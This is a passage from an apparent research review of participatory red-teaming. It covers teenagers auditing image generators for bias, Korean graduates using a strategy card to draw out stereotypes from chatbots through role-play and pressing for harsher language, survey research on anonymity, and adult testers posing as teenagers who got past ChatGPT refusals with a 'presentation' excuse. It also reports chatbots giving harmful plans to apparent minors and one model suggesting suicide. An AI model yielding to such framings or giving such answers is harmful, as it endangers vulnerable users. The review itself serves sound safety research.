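Many of the inputs came from hobbies. One girl who crochets asked for pictures of crocheted clothes and saw that they had no recognisable stitches. Another, who knew a lot about sharks, noticed that the generator had drawn the wrong species. Others used what they had learned about at school, such as the misconception that Africa is one poor country covered in jungle.

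Two girls at separate tables tried the phrase "brain rot", one of them because she thought only people her age used it. Inputs like this are the clearest examples of knowledge that comes with being young, unlike crochet, which many adults also do. Identity was another source of inputs. One teenager asked for a picture of a transgender woman, expecting certain stereotypes, but instead noticed a different bias, which was that the woman looked "aryan".

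The teenagers also influenced each other. The workshops took place in the week before a US presidential election, and when one participant asked the image generator for a picture of the future president, it drew one of the candidates. She gasped and told the others, who then tried election topics too. The variety of a group's attacks can therefore depend on current events and on what participants hear from the people near them, as well as on teaching.

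### Before and after a lesson on bias

After the first round, the teenagers discussed how they had found problems. They then had a 15-minute lesson on fairness, which included a definition of harmful bias and a question about how biased AI can hurt people. The examples were AI-generated pictures of a wedding, image search results for "secretary" that showed mostly white women, and search suggestions for a half-typed question about Asian people. The teenagers then tried to break the same three systems again, with the same instructions but about half as much time.

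Solyst and colleagues sorted the inputs into six types and published the percentage in each. The percentages are consistent with totals of 114 inputs before the lesson and 64 after it, which give the counts in this table.

| Type of input | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics, such as elections or climate change | 33 (28.9%) | 9 (14.1%) |
| Invented scenes, such as a sandwich on top of a skyscraper | 23 (20.2%) | 9 (14.1%) |
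| Facts the teenager could check | 19 (16.7%) | 3 (4.7%) |
| Open-ended exploration | 14 (12.3%) | 7 (10.9%) |
| Identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 13 (11.4%) | 31 (48.4%) |
| Trends among teenagers | 12 (10.5%) | 5 (7.8%) |

The teenagers worked at nearly the same pace, producing 56% as many inputs in about half the time. But the effective number of types fell from 5.6 to 4.4, out of a possible six. The smaller number of inputs explains very little of this drop, because random samples of 64 inputs from the first round would average about 5.5 effective types.

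The fall in variety comes entirely from the growth of identity inputs. Among the other five types, the effective number was 4.7 in both rounds, so the lesson did not steer the teenagers away from any one of them. An organiser who kept the inputs from both rounds would have a set as varied as the first round's (5.6), with more than three times as many identity inputs. Letting people try before teaching them may be an easy way to keep their own ideas.

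The faults the teenagers identified changed in the same direction. Harmful bias rose from 34.5% to 69.7% of the faults, while misinformation fell from 40% to 22.7% and technical failings from 21.8% to 6.1%. Bias already made up about a third of the faults in the first round, when only 11% of inputs concerned identity, so the teenagers could evidently recognise some bias without a lesson, even when looking for something else.

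### Depth or breadth

Solyst and colleagues conclude that teaching gave the teenagers "more developed hypotheses about what and how to audit". They describe a move from technical faults to social ones and greater depth, but they don't claim that the teenagers tried a wider range of things. They say that identity is not necessarily a more important subject than the others, but they treat the move towards it as evidence that the teenagers understood AI's social effects better.

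A change of subject doesn't necessarily mean deeper testing, though. A teenager who asks for pictures of engineers just after seeing biased pictures of secretaries has taken up the lesson's topic, but may not have thought any harder about how to test it.

The share of open-ended inputs in the table bears more directly on hypotheses, because the teenagers often typed these inputs out of curiosity, without expecting any particular result. If the lesson had made them plan their tests much more, this share should have dropped clearly, but it fell only from 12.3% to 10.9%. The hypotheses behind the other inputs may have improved, but the evidence for that is researchers' notes and a few individual histories, and nobody scored the hypotheses before and after the lesson.

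The best evidence of depth comes from the last part of the workshop, when the teenagers used a tool that showed pictures for two descriptions side by side. They first saw example pairs that differed in one respect, such as a boy with a bow and a girl with a bow. This is instruction in method, because a tester who changes only one detail can see whether it makes a difference, which a single picture can't show.

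Two of the younger girls had not tried to bring out social bias in either round, even after the lesson, but they did with the tool. One compared pictures of an African American and a white American in their neighbourhoods, and worried that children would grow up thinking some groups have better houses. A boy compared pictures of a "genius person" and a "dumb person" and decided the generator should refuse to draw the second.

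The teenagers then filled in a report on what they had found. The researchers judged that 19 of the 20 reports described something harmful and 18 gave compelling reasoning. The form helped because it prompted the teenagers to explain their finding, identify who was harmed and suggest an improvement, whereas the worksheets had only a space for observations. The teenagers may have done some of the extra reasoning earlier but had nowhere to write it down.

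All 20 reports were about identity, so their effective number, measured with the same six types, is 1. The example pairs had contrasted gender and nationality, and the form offered a menu of identity characteristics for describing who could be harmed. The form was poorly suited to reporting other faults, such as a badly drawn shark. The teenagers probably gained depth at this stage, but only on identity, the subject that the examples and the form shared. In the experiments on fixation, designers who were shown examples also explored fewer categories of ideas.

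Solyst and colleagues themselves warn that such support may narrow young people's focus, when a main reason for inviting them is to find behaviour that others would miss. The mood also changed. The teenagers laughed and talked during the open rounds, but they used the tool mostly alone, and the emotions they most often reported were surprise and disgust.

### Other explanations for the change

The lesson was one of several differences between the two rounds. By the second round, the teenagers had practised and used up some of their first ideas, so a girl who had already tested sharks had a reason to try something else. They had also heard each other's methods in the discussion, and they knew they had less time.

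Any of these could have changed what they tried, but none explains very well why both groups moved so strongly towards identity, whose share rose from 0% to 36% in one group and from 23% to 68% in the other. The lesson is the most likely cause, but all its examples concerned social bias, so the study mainly shows what happens when people are taught a topic. A lesson with examples from medicine, politics and arithmetic might have led people to try a wider range of things in the second round.

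The two groups also had different starting points. In the group that began at 23%, one girl had mentioned bias in the opening discussion, using an example of AI-generated pictures of CEOs. She had heard the example more than six months earlier, when the same research team visited another after-school programme. (The paper places her remark in this group but gives her a code from the other one.) Her single comment may have been enough to steer some participants before any formal teaching began, though two groups are too few to prove it.

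### Protecting the teenagers

Solyst and colleagues obtained parental permission and the teenagers' assent. Participants could skip any activity or question, or leave. The researchers told them not to enter personal information or prompts unfit for school, but they could write down unsuitable output if a system produced it. The team took notes on conversations, photographed the worksheets, and recorded the laptop screens without sound. To protect privacy, it did not record whole sessions.

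These are sensible precautions, but they limit the findings. The school rule would exclude many questions about sex, drugs or self-harm, which teenagers may well ask a chatbot in private. Inappropriate content made up only 2.8% of the faults over both rounds, perhaps partly because of this rule. The claim about hypotheses depends partly on what the teenagers said aloud, but without recorded sound, only the remarks that a researcher wrote down survive.

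### Twenty South Koreans and a card of strategies

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the study from which Feffer and colleagues took their KAIST instructions. The study was about prejudice against people who attend universities outside Seoul, which can affect hiring, friendships and marriage in South Korea. Kim and colleagues chose this prejudice partly because it passes for a fair judgement of merit, so outsiders may not recognise it.

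The 20 participants were aged 19 to 38, and all were students or graduates of regional universities. They took part by video call and received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Each chose which chatbot to attack, and most picked ChatGPT.

Participants first had a 20-minute lesson on biased AI systems, the purpose of red-teaming, and how to record and rate an attack. They also received an optional card of six strategies with fill-in templates. The card's examples came from unrelated subjects because the researchers did not want to steer anyone towards particular attacks. Most participants kept the card open in a separate window throughout.

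In 45 minutes the participants made 82 attacks, or about four each. An attack took 6.7 turns on average, and the longest took 26. The participants themselves rated 52 attacks (63%) as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous.

This success rate is hard to compare with those of other studies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) points out that inconsistent judgements of harm make such comparisons less reliable. For example, if a chatbot plays a snob at a user's request, judges may disagree about whether the response is a fault or just fiction. Some of Kim's participants were unsure themselves, and chose "ambiguous" when they felt they had asked for the stereotype too directly.

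| Strategy | On the card | Attacks | People who used it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the chatbot play a prejudiced person | Yes | 37 | 17 | 70% |
| Stating a prejudice and inviting agreement | Yes | 25 | 14 | 68% |
| Asking for a report of what society thinks | Yes | 16 | 10 | 44% |
| Setting up a scene of discrimination | Yes | 11 | 10 | 82% |
| Pressing for harsher language | No | 9 | 7 | 100% |
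| Giving a context that seems to justify the request | Yes | 6 | 5 | 100% |

The two perfect scores come from only 15 uses combined. Pressing for harsher language also has a built-in advantage, because people are most likely to try it once a chatbot has started to cooperate.

Role-play appears in 37 of the 82 attacks, or 45%. The counts in the table add up to 104 because one attack can use several strategies. The effective number of strategies, based on each one's share of the 104, is 5.0 out of six, which looks fairly even. This calculation counts a role-play that also invites agreement twice. If each attack had only one label, and every attack that used role-play were labeled role-play, its share would rise from 36% to 45% and the effective number would probably be lower.

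The choice of categories is a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues started from the card's six strategies, dropped one (giving instructions indirectly) and added one (pressing for harsher language). Strategies from the card make up 91% of the labels. The participants may have followed the card closely. Starting from the card may also have led the researchers to see its strategies in the attacks and to put less familiar ideas in the closest category.

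The 20 participants used about three strategies each on average, in about four attacks (the number of people who used each strategy adds up to 63). Many chose the same strategies, with 17 using role-play and 14 inviting agreement. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 had no such card and missed this kind of role-play. The card may explain the difference, but role-play had also become much better known in the meantime.

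### Where the ideas came from

Most participants struggled at first with refusals and stalled conversations, but improved quickly after their first success. Many then reused the pattern that had worked and changed the details. Five of one woman's eight attacks were role-plays in which the chatbot played an interviewer, a member of an online forum or someone connected with a blind date.

Anthropic's crowdworkers also reused templates, but they often just swapped one group for another. The woman in Kim's study kept the same target and changed the setting, each time to one where graduates of regional universities actually face prejudice. Her attacks would look repetitive if counted by strategy but varied if counted by setting. The study can't measure variety across harms, because every participant looked for the same harm.

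The settings often came from the participants' own lives. A private tutor had heard from older students that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He wondered whether people really talked like that, so he had the chatbot write a scene in which a parent interviews such a tutor and then gossips about him to a friend. Others remembered how a past insult had felt and asked questions meant to produce the same feeling. One participant said his follow-up questions came from understanding the situation as a member of the group.

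The card therefore seems to have supplied much of the form of the attacks, while much of the content came from lived experience. Kim and colleagues used unrelated examples to try to teach the form without influencing the content. The participants said that examples aimed at regional universities, or other people's successful prompts, would have been more useful. Those might have produced results faster, but the experiments on fixation suggest that they would also have made people's attacks more alike. Ren and colleagues observed among professional testers in China that even a list meant as a flexible guide can become a rigid script.

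Participants also drew on experience when they judged the replies. Some replies treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the graduate to overcome it by personal effort. Participants consistently rated these replies as harmful because they presented a social problem as a private one. An outsider might read the advice as encouragement, but no outsiders rated the replies, so the study doesn't establish how many would have disagreed.

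### The missing comparison groups

Solyst and colleagues included a round before the lesson, but Kim's participants were all taught from the start, so two opposite accounts of the card's effect remain possible.

The published figures don't show whether the teaching widened or narrowed the variety of attacks. It may have widened what people tried, because early attacks often stalled, and without the hints some people might have asked the same blunt question several times and given up. One participant said that she kept returning to the hints until she got the hang of it. But the teaching may have narrowed the group's range, because twenty people left alone might have found many more ways in. At least one participant was willing to search elsewhere, ignoring the templates and looking up attack methods in academic papers.

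It is also unclear how much of the success rate was due to teaching and how much to experience. To separate the two, researchers would need to test outsiders with the same card and graduates without it. Participants were convinced that outsiders could not have asked such deep questions, but they had not seen any outsiders try. In STAR, where members and outsiders attacked under the same conditions, neither group broke the assigned rule significantly more often than the other.

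A comparison group would have been useful for the teenagers too. If some had spent the 15 minutes on an unrelated activity and then tried again, their second round would have shown how much people change their inputs through practice alone.

### Distress and pride

Kim's participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. The effect sizes in this table are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. (Those in the last two rows follow from the published test statistics.)

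| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to stereotype them) | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for their own group) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | Not significant | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | Not significant | 0.09 | 0.708 |

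The first three results are strong for such a small study. The fall in collective self-esteem was only just significant, and would not be significant after correcting for testing six outcomes. Kim and colleagues describe individual self-esteem as stable, and suggest that participants protected it by seeing their pain as a contribution to others. But with 20 people, this test can detect only changes of about 0.47 or more. Individual self-esteem also fell slightly in the sample, so a modest real fall remains possible.

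Some of the distress may have come from the work rather than the insults. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating also had larger rises in negative emotions. A comparison group attacking a chatbot on a neutral subject would help separate the two causes. But the interviews leave little doubt that the content hurt. Several participants, including one who said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", took the chatbot's answers as society's hidden opinion because it had learned from so many people's writing.

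The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because their reactions were worrying. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the insults instead of contesting them. Others felt that their future might not turn out well, felt that their university mattered more than anything they could achieve, or felt drained and ashamed. One participant who never got the chatbot to give in also felt ashamed, because he had repeatedly used his own experiences to try to make it call him inferior. Others were relieved when it refused, and some were moved when it defended them.

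Most participants nevertheless liked the experience and said they would take part again. Fourteen wanted more than 45 minutes. Participants were proud of finding faults and of doing something that might protect others like them, and they enjoyed attacking a tool they had only thought of as a helper. Several said they would trust chatbots less, and one wanted schools to teach red-teaming.

These gains in agency are believable, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for distress. Kim and colleagues measured distress on a scale before and after the task, but learned about agency only from interviews afterwards. The participants had volunteered knowing what the study involved, and the lesson had presented red-teaming as a way to make AI safer. Pride and distress could also last for different lengths of time, and the study did not follow up with participants later to find out.

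### Screening, breaks and debriefing

Of the 117 people who expressed interest, Kim and colleagues excluded seven because a questionnaire showed possible signs of trauma, and gave those seven information about counselling. The screening was prudent, but the results may understate the distress an unscreened group would feel. It may also have removed some of the people with the most painful knowledge of the prejudice.

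In the advertisement, the researchers warned applicants about offensive content, and they explained the risks again before starting. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. Staff with training in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. After the attacks, participants had a break of at least five minutes with a guided breathing video, which the paper calls optional in one place and mandatory in another. The session ended with an interview and a debriefing, which presented discomfort as a natural reaction and gave details of free counselling. Nobody reported lasting distress to the team, though people who feel ashamed may not get in touch.

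Every participant had the same safeguards, so the study can't show which ones helped. Kim and colleagues propose two changes based on what participants told them. One is to teach people beforehand that chatbots can confidently state baseless claims, so that testers are less likely to take an insult as society's view of them. This could be worth teaching for the testers' own sake, whatever its effect on the variety of their attacks.

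The other is to also count an unprejudiced answer as a success. In this study, a participant succeeded only when the chatbot insulted people like her. Recording good answers would make failed attacks less disappointing and give developers examples to build on. It might also give testers less reason to repeat a role-play that has already worked, but Kim and colleagues have not tried this approach.

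## Research on anonymity and candour

Kim's participants attacked chatbots during a video call, and researchers walked round the tables while Solyst's teenagers typed. Both groups knew the organisers would see what they wrote. Some may have avoided questions they would have asked alone, but neither study had a private condition for comparison.

STAR, the DEF CON events and Singapore's challenges didn't compare named testers with anonymous ones either. Most of the evidence on candour comes from decades of survey research on how to get people to admit to drug use, sex and crime. Applying it to red-teaming is an inference, which is safer for some kinds of information than for others.

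### Hidden from whom

A promise of anonymity means little until the organiser says who will be unable to identify the tester.

| Who might identify the tester | What the tester may fear | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Embarrassment or disapproval | A private session and no names in the records |
| The developer | Losing an account | Using the organiser's account |
| Other participants | Ridicule, or rivals copying a good attack | Screens that others can't see |
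| Parents | Punishment or awkward questions | Testing away from home and family devices |
| The public | Being recognised in published data | Removing names and telling details |

A tester who is anonymous to one party is often identifiable to another. The developer can identify a volunteer who logs in to her own chatbot account, even if the organiser never asks her name. A pupil on a borrowed laptop may be anonymous to the developer, but the classmate at the next desk can see who is typing.

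Removing names may also not be enough to preserve anonymity when attacks draw on personal experience. The tutor in Kim's study based a scene on gossip from older students about parents in one area, and those students might recognise it.

Some organisers hide the model's name from testers, as Singapore's did by giving models codenames. This keeps testers' opinions of a brand from affecting the results but gives testers no privacy.

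### Surveys on paper and by computer

In 1995, Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 American males aged 15 to 19 to answer sensitive questions on paper or by computer. Those in the computer group heard the questions through headphones and answered by pressing keys. Portner (1998) reported some of the results in *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior*, an article for the newspaper Education Week.

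| Behaviour reported | On paper | By computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex with another male | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Crack cocaine in the past year | 3.3% | 6% |
| Carrying a gun in the past month | 8% | 12% |

Only about a fifth of the sample, or roughly 340 people, answered on paper, so the 1.5% is about five people. Three more admissions on paper would have cut the ratio in the first row from 3.7 to about 2.3. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

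One of the researchers, Laura Lindberg, suggested that answers stored in a computer feel less likely to be read by others. Privacy is a better explanation than poor readers struggling with the paper version, because poor reading should also have affected answers about less stigmatised behaviour, and the two groups answered those questions very similarly.

Researchers usually assume that higher self-reported figures for health-risk behaviour are more accurate. *Assessment of Factors Affecting the Validity of Self-Reported Health-Risk Behavior Among Adolescents* (Brener, Billy and Grady, 2003) describes a study that checked this for smoking. Teenagers reported more smoking when surveyed at school than when surveyed at home, and the school figure was closer to the result of a biochemical test.

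Privacy also seems to matter more to teenagers than to adults. In another study that Brener and colleagues review, 36% more adolescents reported drinking in the past month when they filled in a form themselves than when an interviewer asked them. Among adults, the difference was negligible.

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, conclude that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design and whether the person has anything embarrassing to report. Of these two factors, an organiser can change only the design.

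Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, combined 460 comparisons of paper and computer surveys from 48 samples. On average, the share of people admitting to a behaviour was 1.19 times as high by computer as on paper, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.11 to 1.28. If 10% admitted something on paper, about 12% would admit it by computer. This effect is much smaller than the most striking result from Turner and colleagues.

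The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The ratios for delinquency (1.14) and for questions about abuse and suicide attempts (1.07) were not statistically significant. The last result is a reason for caution when recruiting affected users, because it suggests a computer may do little to help people disclose what others have done to them.

Gnambs and Kaspar included only anonymous surveys, so their ratio measures what a computer adds when respondents are already anonymous, not the effect of anonymity itself. The surveys date from 1991 to 2010, and people who now expect companies to store what they type may find a computer less reassuring.

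### Who can see the screen

Having other people nearby can cancel out the computer's advantage in eliciting candid answers. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, Beebe, Harrison and colleagues (1998) compared paper and computer answers from 368 adolescents. Those using paper reported more of most behaviours, including drug use and crime. Among the computer users, those sitting very close to other students reported the least. Beebe and colleagues attributed this to the lack of privacy in most school computer rooms.

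Gnambs and Kaspar cite experiments in which adolescents reported less drinking and marijuana use when their parents were present. One study found this effect when adolescents answered on paper but not on a computer, perhaps because a parent could more easily read the paper.

An interviewer who is present but doesn't intervene may affect candour less. A study in Brener's review found no difference in reported smoking between teenagers who filled in a form at home with an interviewer present and those who received it by post. Gnambs and Kaspar also found no clear effect of an interviewer's presence when people filled in the questionnaire themselves. If this carries over to red-teaming, a researcher who sits quietly in the room would inhibit testers less than one who asks what they are typing.

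Gnambs and Kaspar describe an experiment in which people's answers depended on whether they thought a human was watching, not on whether one was. An organiser who protects testers well but explains the protection badly may therefore get little extra candour. A false promise of protection might get more, but it would deceive the testers the exercise depends on.

### Online disinhibition

People often show less restraint online than in person. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (2004), the psychologist John Suler attributed this to six factors, including anonymity, invisibility, delays between messages and a weaker sense of authority. He distinguished benign disinhibition, such as confiding a fear to a stranger, from the toxic kind, such as insults and threats.

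Anonymity, invisibility and lack of eye contact usually occur together online, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak separated them in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* (2012). They had 142 people discuss a dilemma with a stranger by online chat and try to agree on a solution, and they varied whether the partners were anonymous, could see each other and could make eye contact. Lack of eye contact contributed most to hostile behaviour.

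Sending the researcher out of the room may change a tester's behaviour more than removing her name would, because a tester alone with a chatbot has no eye contact with anyone. This inference is tentative because the experiment measured hostility between people, and red-teaming needs candour. A tester who feels free to swear at a chatbot may still be unwilling to ask it about a sexually transmitted infection.

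### Careless and joking answers

People who disclose more are not necessarily telling the truth. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (2012), by Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, describes three experiments with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their answers less accurate and more careless. The researchers argued that people who can't be held to account have less reason to make an effort.

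According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers cautioned that the result might not apply to face-to-face interviews with a promise of confidentiality. They were most concerned about students who complete questionnaires as a course requirement. A school class required to take part in a red-teaming exercise might behave like those students. Volunteers who have suffered from the prejudice they are testing for have more reason to take care.

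Teenagers may also exaggerate, since drinking, drugs and sex can bring status. Brener and colleagues describe a study of 3,491 Canadian pupils that included a question about a drug that doesn't exist. Few claimed to have taken it, but those who did were more likely to report using real drugs at the highest possible frequency.

A few joke answers can badly distort the results for a small group. Suppose that four of 200 teenagers in an exercise are deaf, and 2% of the other 196 say they are deaf as a joke. That adds about four people, so about half of the testers recorded as deaf would be hearing. A comparison between members of a group and outsiders, like the one in STAR, would then be close to worthless for that group.

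Attacks are easier to check than testers' self-reports. If the software logs each conversation, as it did at DEF CON 32, a judge can see whether the system produced the harmful output, and even a prank exposes a fault if it works. Anonymity therefore reduces accuracy mostly in what testers say about themselves, including their age, their background and how harmful they found an answer.

### What testers may hold back

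The survey research applies most closely to past use of chatbots, because organisers would normally ask about it in a questionnaire. A teenager who has used a chatbot for sexual role-play has much the same reasons to deny it as one who has smoked marijuana. If the average ratio from Gnambs and Kaspar held here, for every 20 people who would admit such use on paper, about 24 would admit it on a computer.

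Red-teaming gives people an excuse to ask questions they really want answered. A girl who asks how to hide an eating disorder, for example, can say she was only testing the system. This excuse might make testers more candid than survey respondents, even when the testers aren't anonymous. But the organiser then can't tell which questions are sincere, and may miss a girl who needs help.

Survey researchers sometimes create this kind of cover deliberately, with a method called the randomised response technique. Suppose each tester secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer a sensitive question, such as whether they have ever asked a chatbot about self-harm. Those who get tails answer a harmless one to which half of people would say yes. Nobody else knows which question a tester answered. If x is the true share for the sensitive question and 40% of all answers are yes, then

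0.40 = 0.5x + 0.5 × 0.5

and x is 0.30, or 30%.

The coin adds a lot of noise. The margin of error would be about 43 percentage points either way with 20 testers, as in Kim's study, and about four with the 2,244 people at DEF CON 31. The gain in candour may also be small. In one study of adolescents that Brener and colleagues describe, the technique produced slightly higher figures than an ordinary questionnaire for alcohol but not for marijuana or cocaine. The technique also works only for yes-or-no questions, so it can't help a tester who is reluctant to type an attack.

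Teenagers may avoid using slang around adults because they are embarrassed, don't want adults to learn a word, or assume adults won't understand why it matters. Two of Solyst's participants typed "brain rot" with researchers in the room, so the presence of adults doesn't stop all youth slang. But that phrase is mild, so it is little evidence of whether they would have typed sexual slang or words their classmates use to insult each other.

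Testers may withhold successful attacks for reasons other than shame. Some may fear that the developer will close their accounts, and anonymity could ease that fear. Others may be saving an attack for a contest with a bigger prize, or may want public credit, which anonymity would prevent.

### Hobbyists who test in public

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) comes closest to observing how testers treat their own identities. In December 2022 and January 2023, the researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, some professionally but most in their own time. They started with the people most active in online discussions of such attacks and asked each to suggest others.

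The acknowledgements name 26 of these people and mention others who preferred to remain anonymous. Many said social credit was one of their motives. One had written a post that about 100,000 people saw, and another hoped someone would hire him to do this work. Only one described any negative feedback for publishing attacks, and that had happened once.

Some participants wanted to keep particular statements separate from their names. One spoke of subjugating AI systems and later asked not to stand out as the person who said it, so Inie and colleagues removed even his participant number from the quotation. They also withheld participant numbers where a quotation would have shown who worked on a professional red team, and they listed job titles separately from the participants. This suggests organisers could let testers choose, item by item, what appears under their names.

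One interview participant found a fault in a counselling model by confiding in it during testing. He told it about his problems, which he described as nothing extreme, and it suggested that he kill himself. Testers who type only invented attacks might never find such a fault. The participant was willing to describe the exchange in a recorded video interview, but he didn't have to say what his problems were.

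Inie and colleagues recruited people who already posted openly, so their sample poorly represents those who want to stay hidden. Of the twelve women and other non-male practitioners they approached, only four agreed to an interview. The researchers also thought it unlikely that anyone would tell them about illegal activity. They did not vary anonymity, so the study can't show whether participants would have said more, or attacked differently, without their names attached.

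Several participants doubted that offensive language, one of the harms that affected users are best placed to judge, was among the most serious. Hobbyists may also need little anonymity because a clever jailbreak shows skill they can be proud of. Affected users may need more, since their attacks may reveal private worries and other details of their lives.

### What anonymity costs

The most serious drawback of anonymity is that organisers can't follow up with distressed participants. If Kim's team had not known which five participants needed further support, it could only have given everyone a helpline number and hoped that those five called.

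Anonymity can also prevent researchers from analysing results by participants' background, as it did with Anthropic's crowdworkers. Organisers can ask for age and gender without names, but in a small workshop those details may be enough to identify someone. Only two of the 17 teenagers in Solyst's study were not girls, so gender and age together could easily identify one person.

Payment and prizes are hard to combine with anonymity. A bank transfer needs a name, and an organiser who doesn't know who is taking part can't easily stop one person from entering more than once. Duplicate accounts would also distort the measures of diversity. If one tester uses a different strategy on each of five accounts, the records will show five people who each used a single strategy.

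Several arrangements fall between full anonymity and putting a name on every attack. Testers can build a record under a pseudonym, which the organiser may or may not be able to trace. With separated records, one file holds names and payment details, another holds the attacks under random codes, and a third party keeps the list that connects them.

| Arrangement | Who can link a person to their attacks | Follow-up on distress | Payment and duplicate control |
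|---|---|---|---|
| Full anonymity | Nobody | Only if the tester asks for help | Difficult |
| Untraceable pseudonym | Nobody, unless the content gives the tester away | By message, if the tester still reads it | Difficult |
| Separated records | Whoever holds the connecting list | Yes, through that person | Possible |
| Confidentiality | The organisers | Yes | Easy |

Separated records look like the best choice for most exercises with affected users. The people who read the attacks don't know who wrote them, but somebody can still reach a tester who seems to be in danger. The records also keep the codes needed to calculate how varied each person's attacks are. The arrangement costs more to run, and testers have to trust whoever keeps the list. For minors, the organiser must also explain the limits of the promise in advance, including any parental right to see records and any duty to report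 danger.

Hiding testers from one another is much simpler, because it may need only separate desks or screens. It could also protect the variety of a group's attacks. The teenagers in Solyst's study picked up election topics from one another, and participants in Inie's regularly borrowed and adapted each other's attacks. Private sessions would prevent most of this copying, but testers would also lose the ideas and encouragement they get from each other. As a compromise, testers could work alone first and share their attacks afterwards, so that the organiser has a record of what each person tried before hearing from the rest.

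## Tests run by adults on minors' behalf

Organisers who doubt that teenagers will be candid, or who worry about what teenagers will see, can run tests without them. Adults can pose as teenagers, professionals who work with children can judge a chatbot's answers, and language models can play the child. Researchers can also study conversations that young people have already had. These methods have uncovered faults without asking minors to elicit harmful responses. It is harder to tell whether they miss faults, because none of the studies that used them had teenagers and adults test the same chatbot and compared their findings.

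### Adults posing as teenagers

In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as three 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Each persona had 20 prewritten questions (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*). The group collected 1,200 answers and judged 638 (53%) harmful. One harmful answer explained how to hide drunkenness at school. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it.

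The group used 20 questions for each of three children, 60 in all, and collected an average of about 20 answers per question. Adults chose the questions, so the 53% figure doesn't estimate how often a 13-year-old would get a harmful answer. The researchers also got past refusals by saying that they needed the information for a presentation. Imran Ahmed, who runs the group, said they weren't trying to trick ChatGPT. Plenty of teenagers might think of the same excuse, but a test scripted by adults can't measure how many would.

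OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who express harmful thoughts to talk to a professional or someone close to them. It also said it was developing tools to detect distress better.

Two more tests followed in November 2025. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, found that four leading chatbots often failed to recognise mental health conditions in young people, although they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teenage account and found weaknesses in areas including age checks and in-chat purchases.

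On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had just finished testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts. According to the method section of the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, some of the accounts used before the launch belonged to supposed 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others to supposed 17-year-olds without one. Staff and child-safety experts held the conversations themselves, in the product that teenagers use.

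The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but after the launch it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. It also fell short of the Institute's 95% standard on three of five severe harms. Pupils could get out of the study hours their parents had set by deleting one word from the message box.

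Some protections got worse after the launch. Repeating the prompts makes the before-and-after comparison more convincing than two unrelated tests would be, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the new mode from the effects of other changes OpenAI may have made to ChatGPT in the same weeks.

Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The Institute's results partly support this objection. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, but the linked parents received no alerts. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The alerts could therefore work better for established teenage users, whose accounts may have months of history, than for testers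 or teenagers who open an account during a crisis.

The result on age detection is also hard to interpret. OpenAI estimates users' ages from clues such as when they are active and what they talk about. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after testers told the chatbot they were 13. The testers were adults, so the system may have correctly detected adult behavior. If the same thing happens to real 13-year-olds, it is a serious fault.

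Robbie Torney, who heads the Institute's assessments, concedes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". He adds that a full assessment can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed.

### Professionals as judges

Adults who pose as teenagers still have to decide which answers would harm a teenager. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, put this question to 19 people in the United States, many of them social workers, therapists or psychologists, who work with vulnerable children. In interviews of up to an hour, each participant saw two or three of 12 invented messages from young people, with two real chatbot answers to each. The researchers based the messages on documented cases of abuse, neglect and deaths linked to social media.

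The practitioners broadly agreed that a chatbot should direct young people to trusted adults, admit its limits and ask questions before giving advice. They objected to flat refusals, which many safety tests count as successes, because a child who already feels alone may conclude that nobody will help. They also noticed dangers that a list of banned content would miss. In one scenario, a 14-year-old wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot helped without mentioning the age gap.

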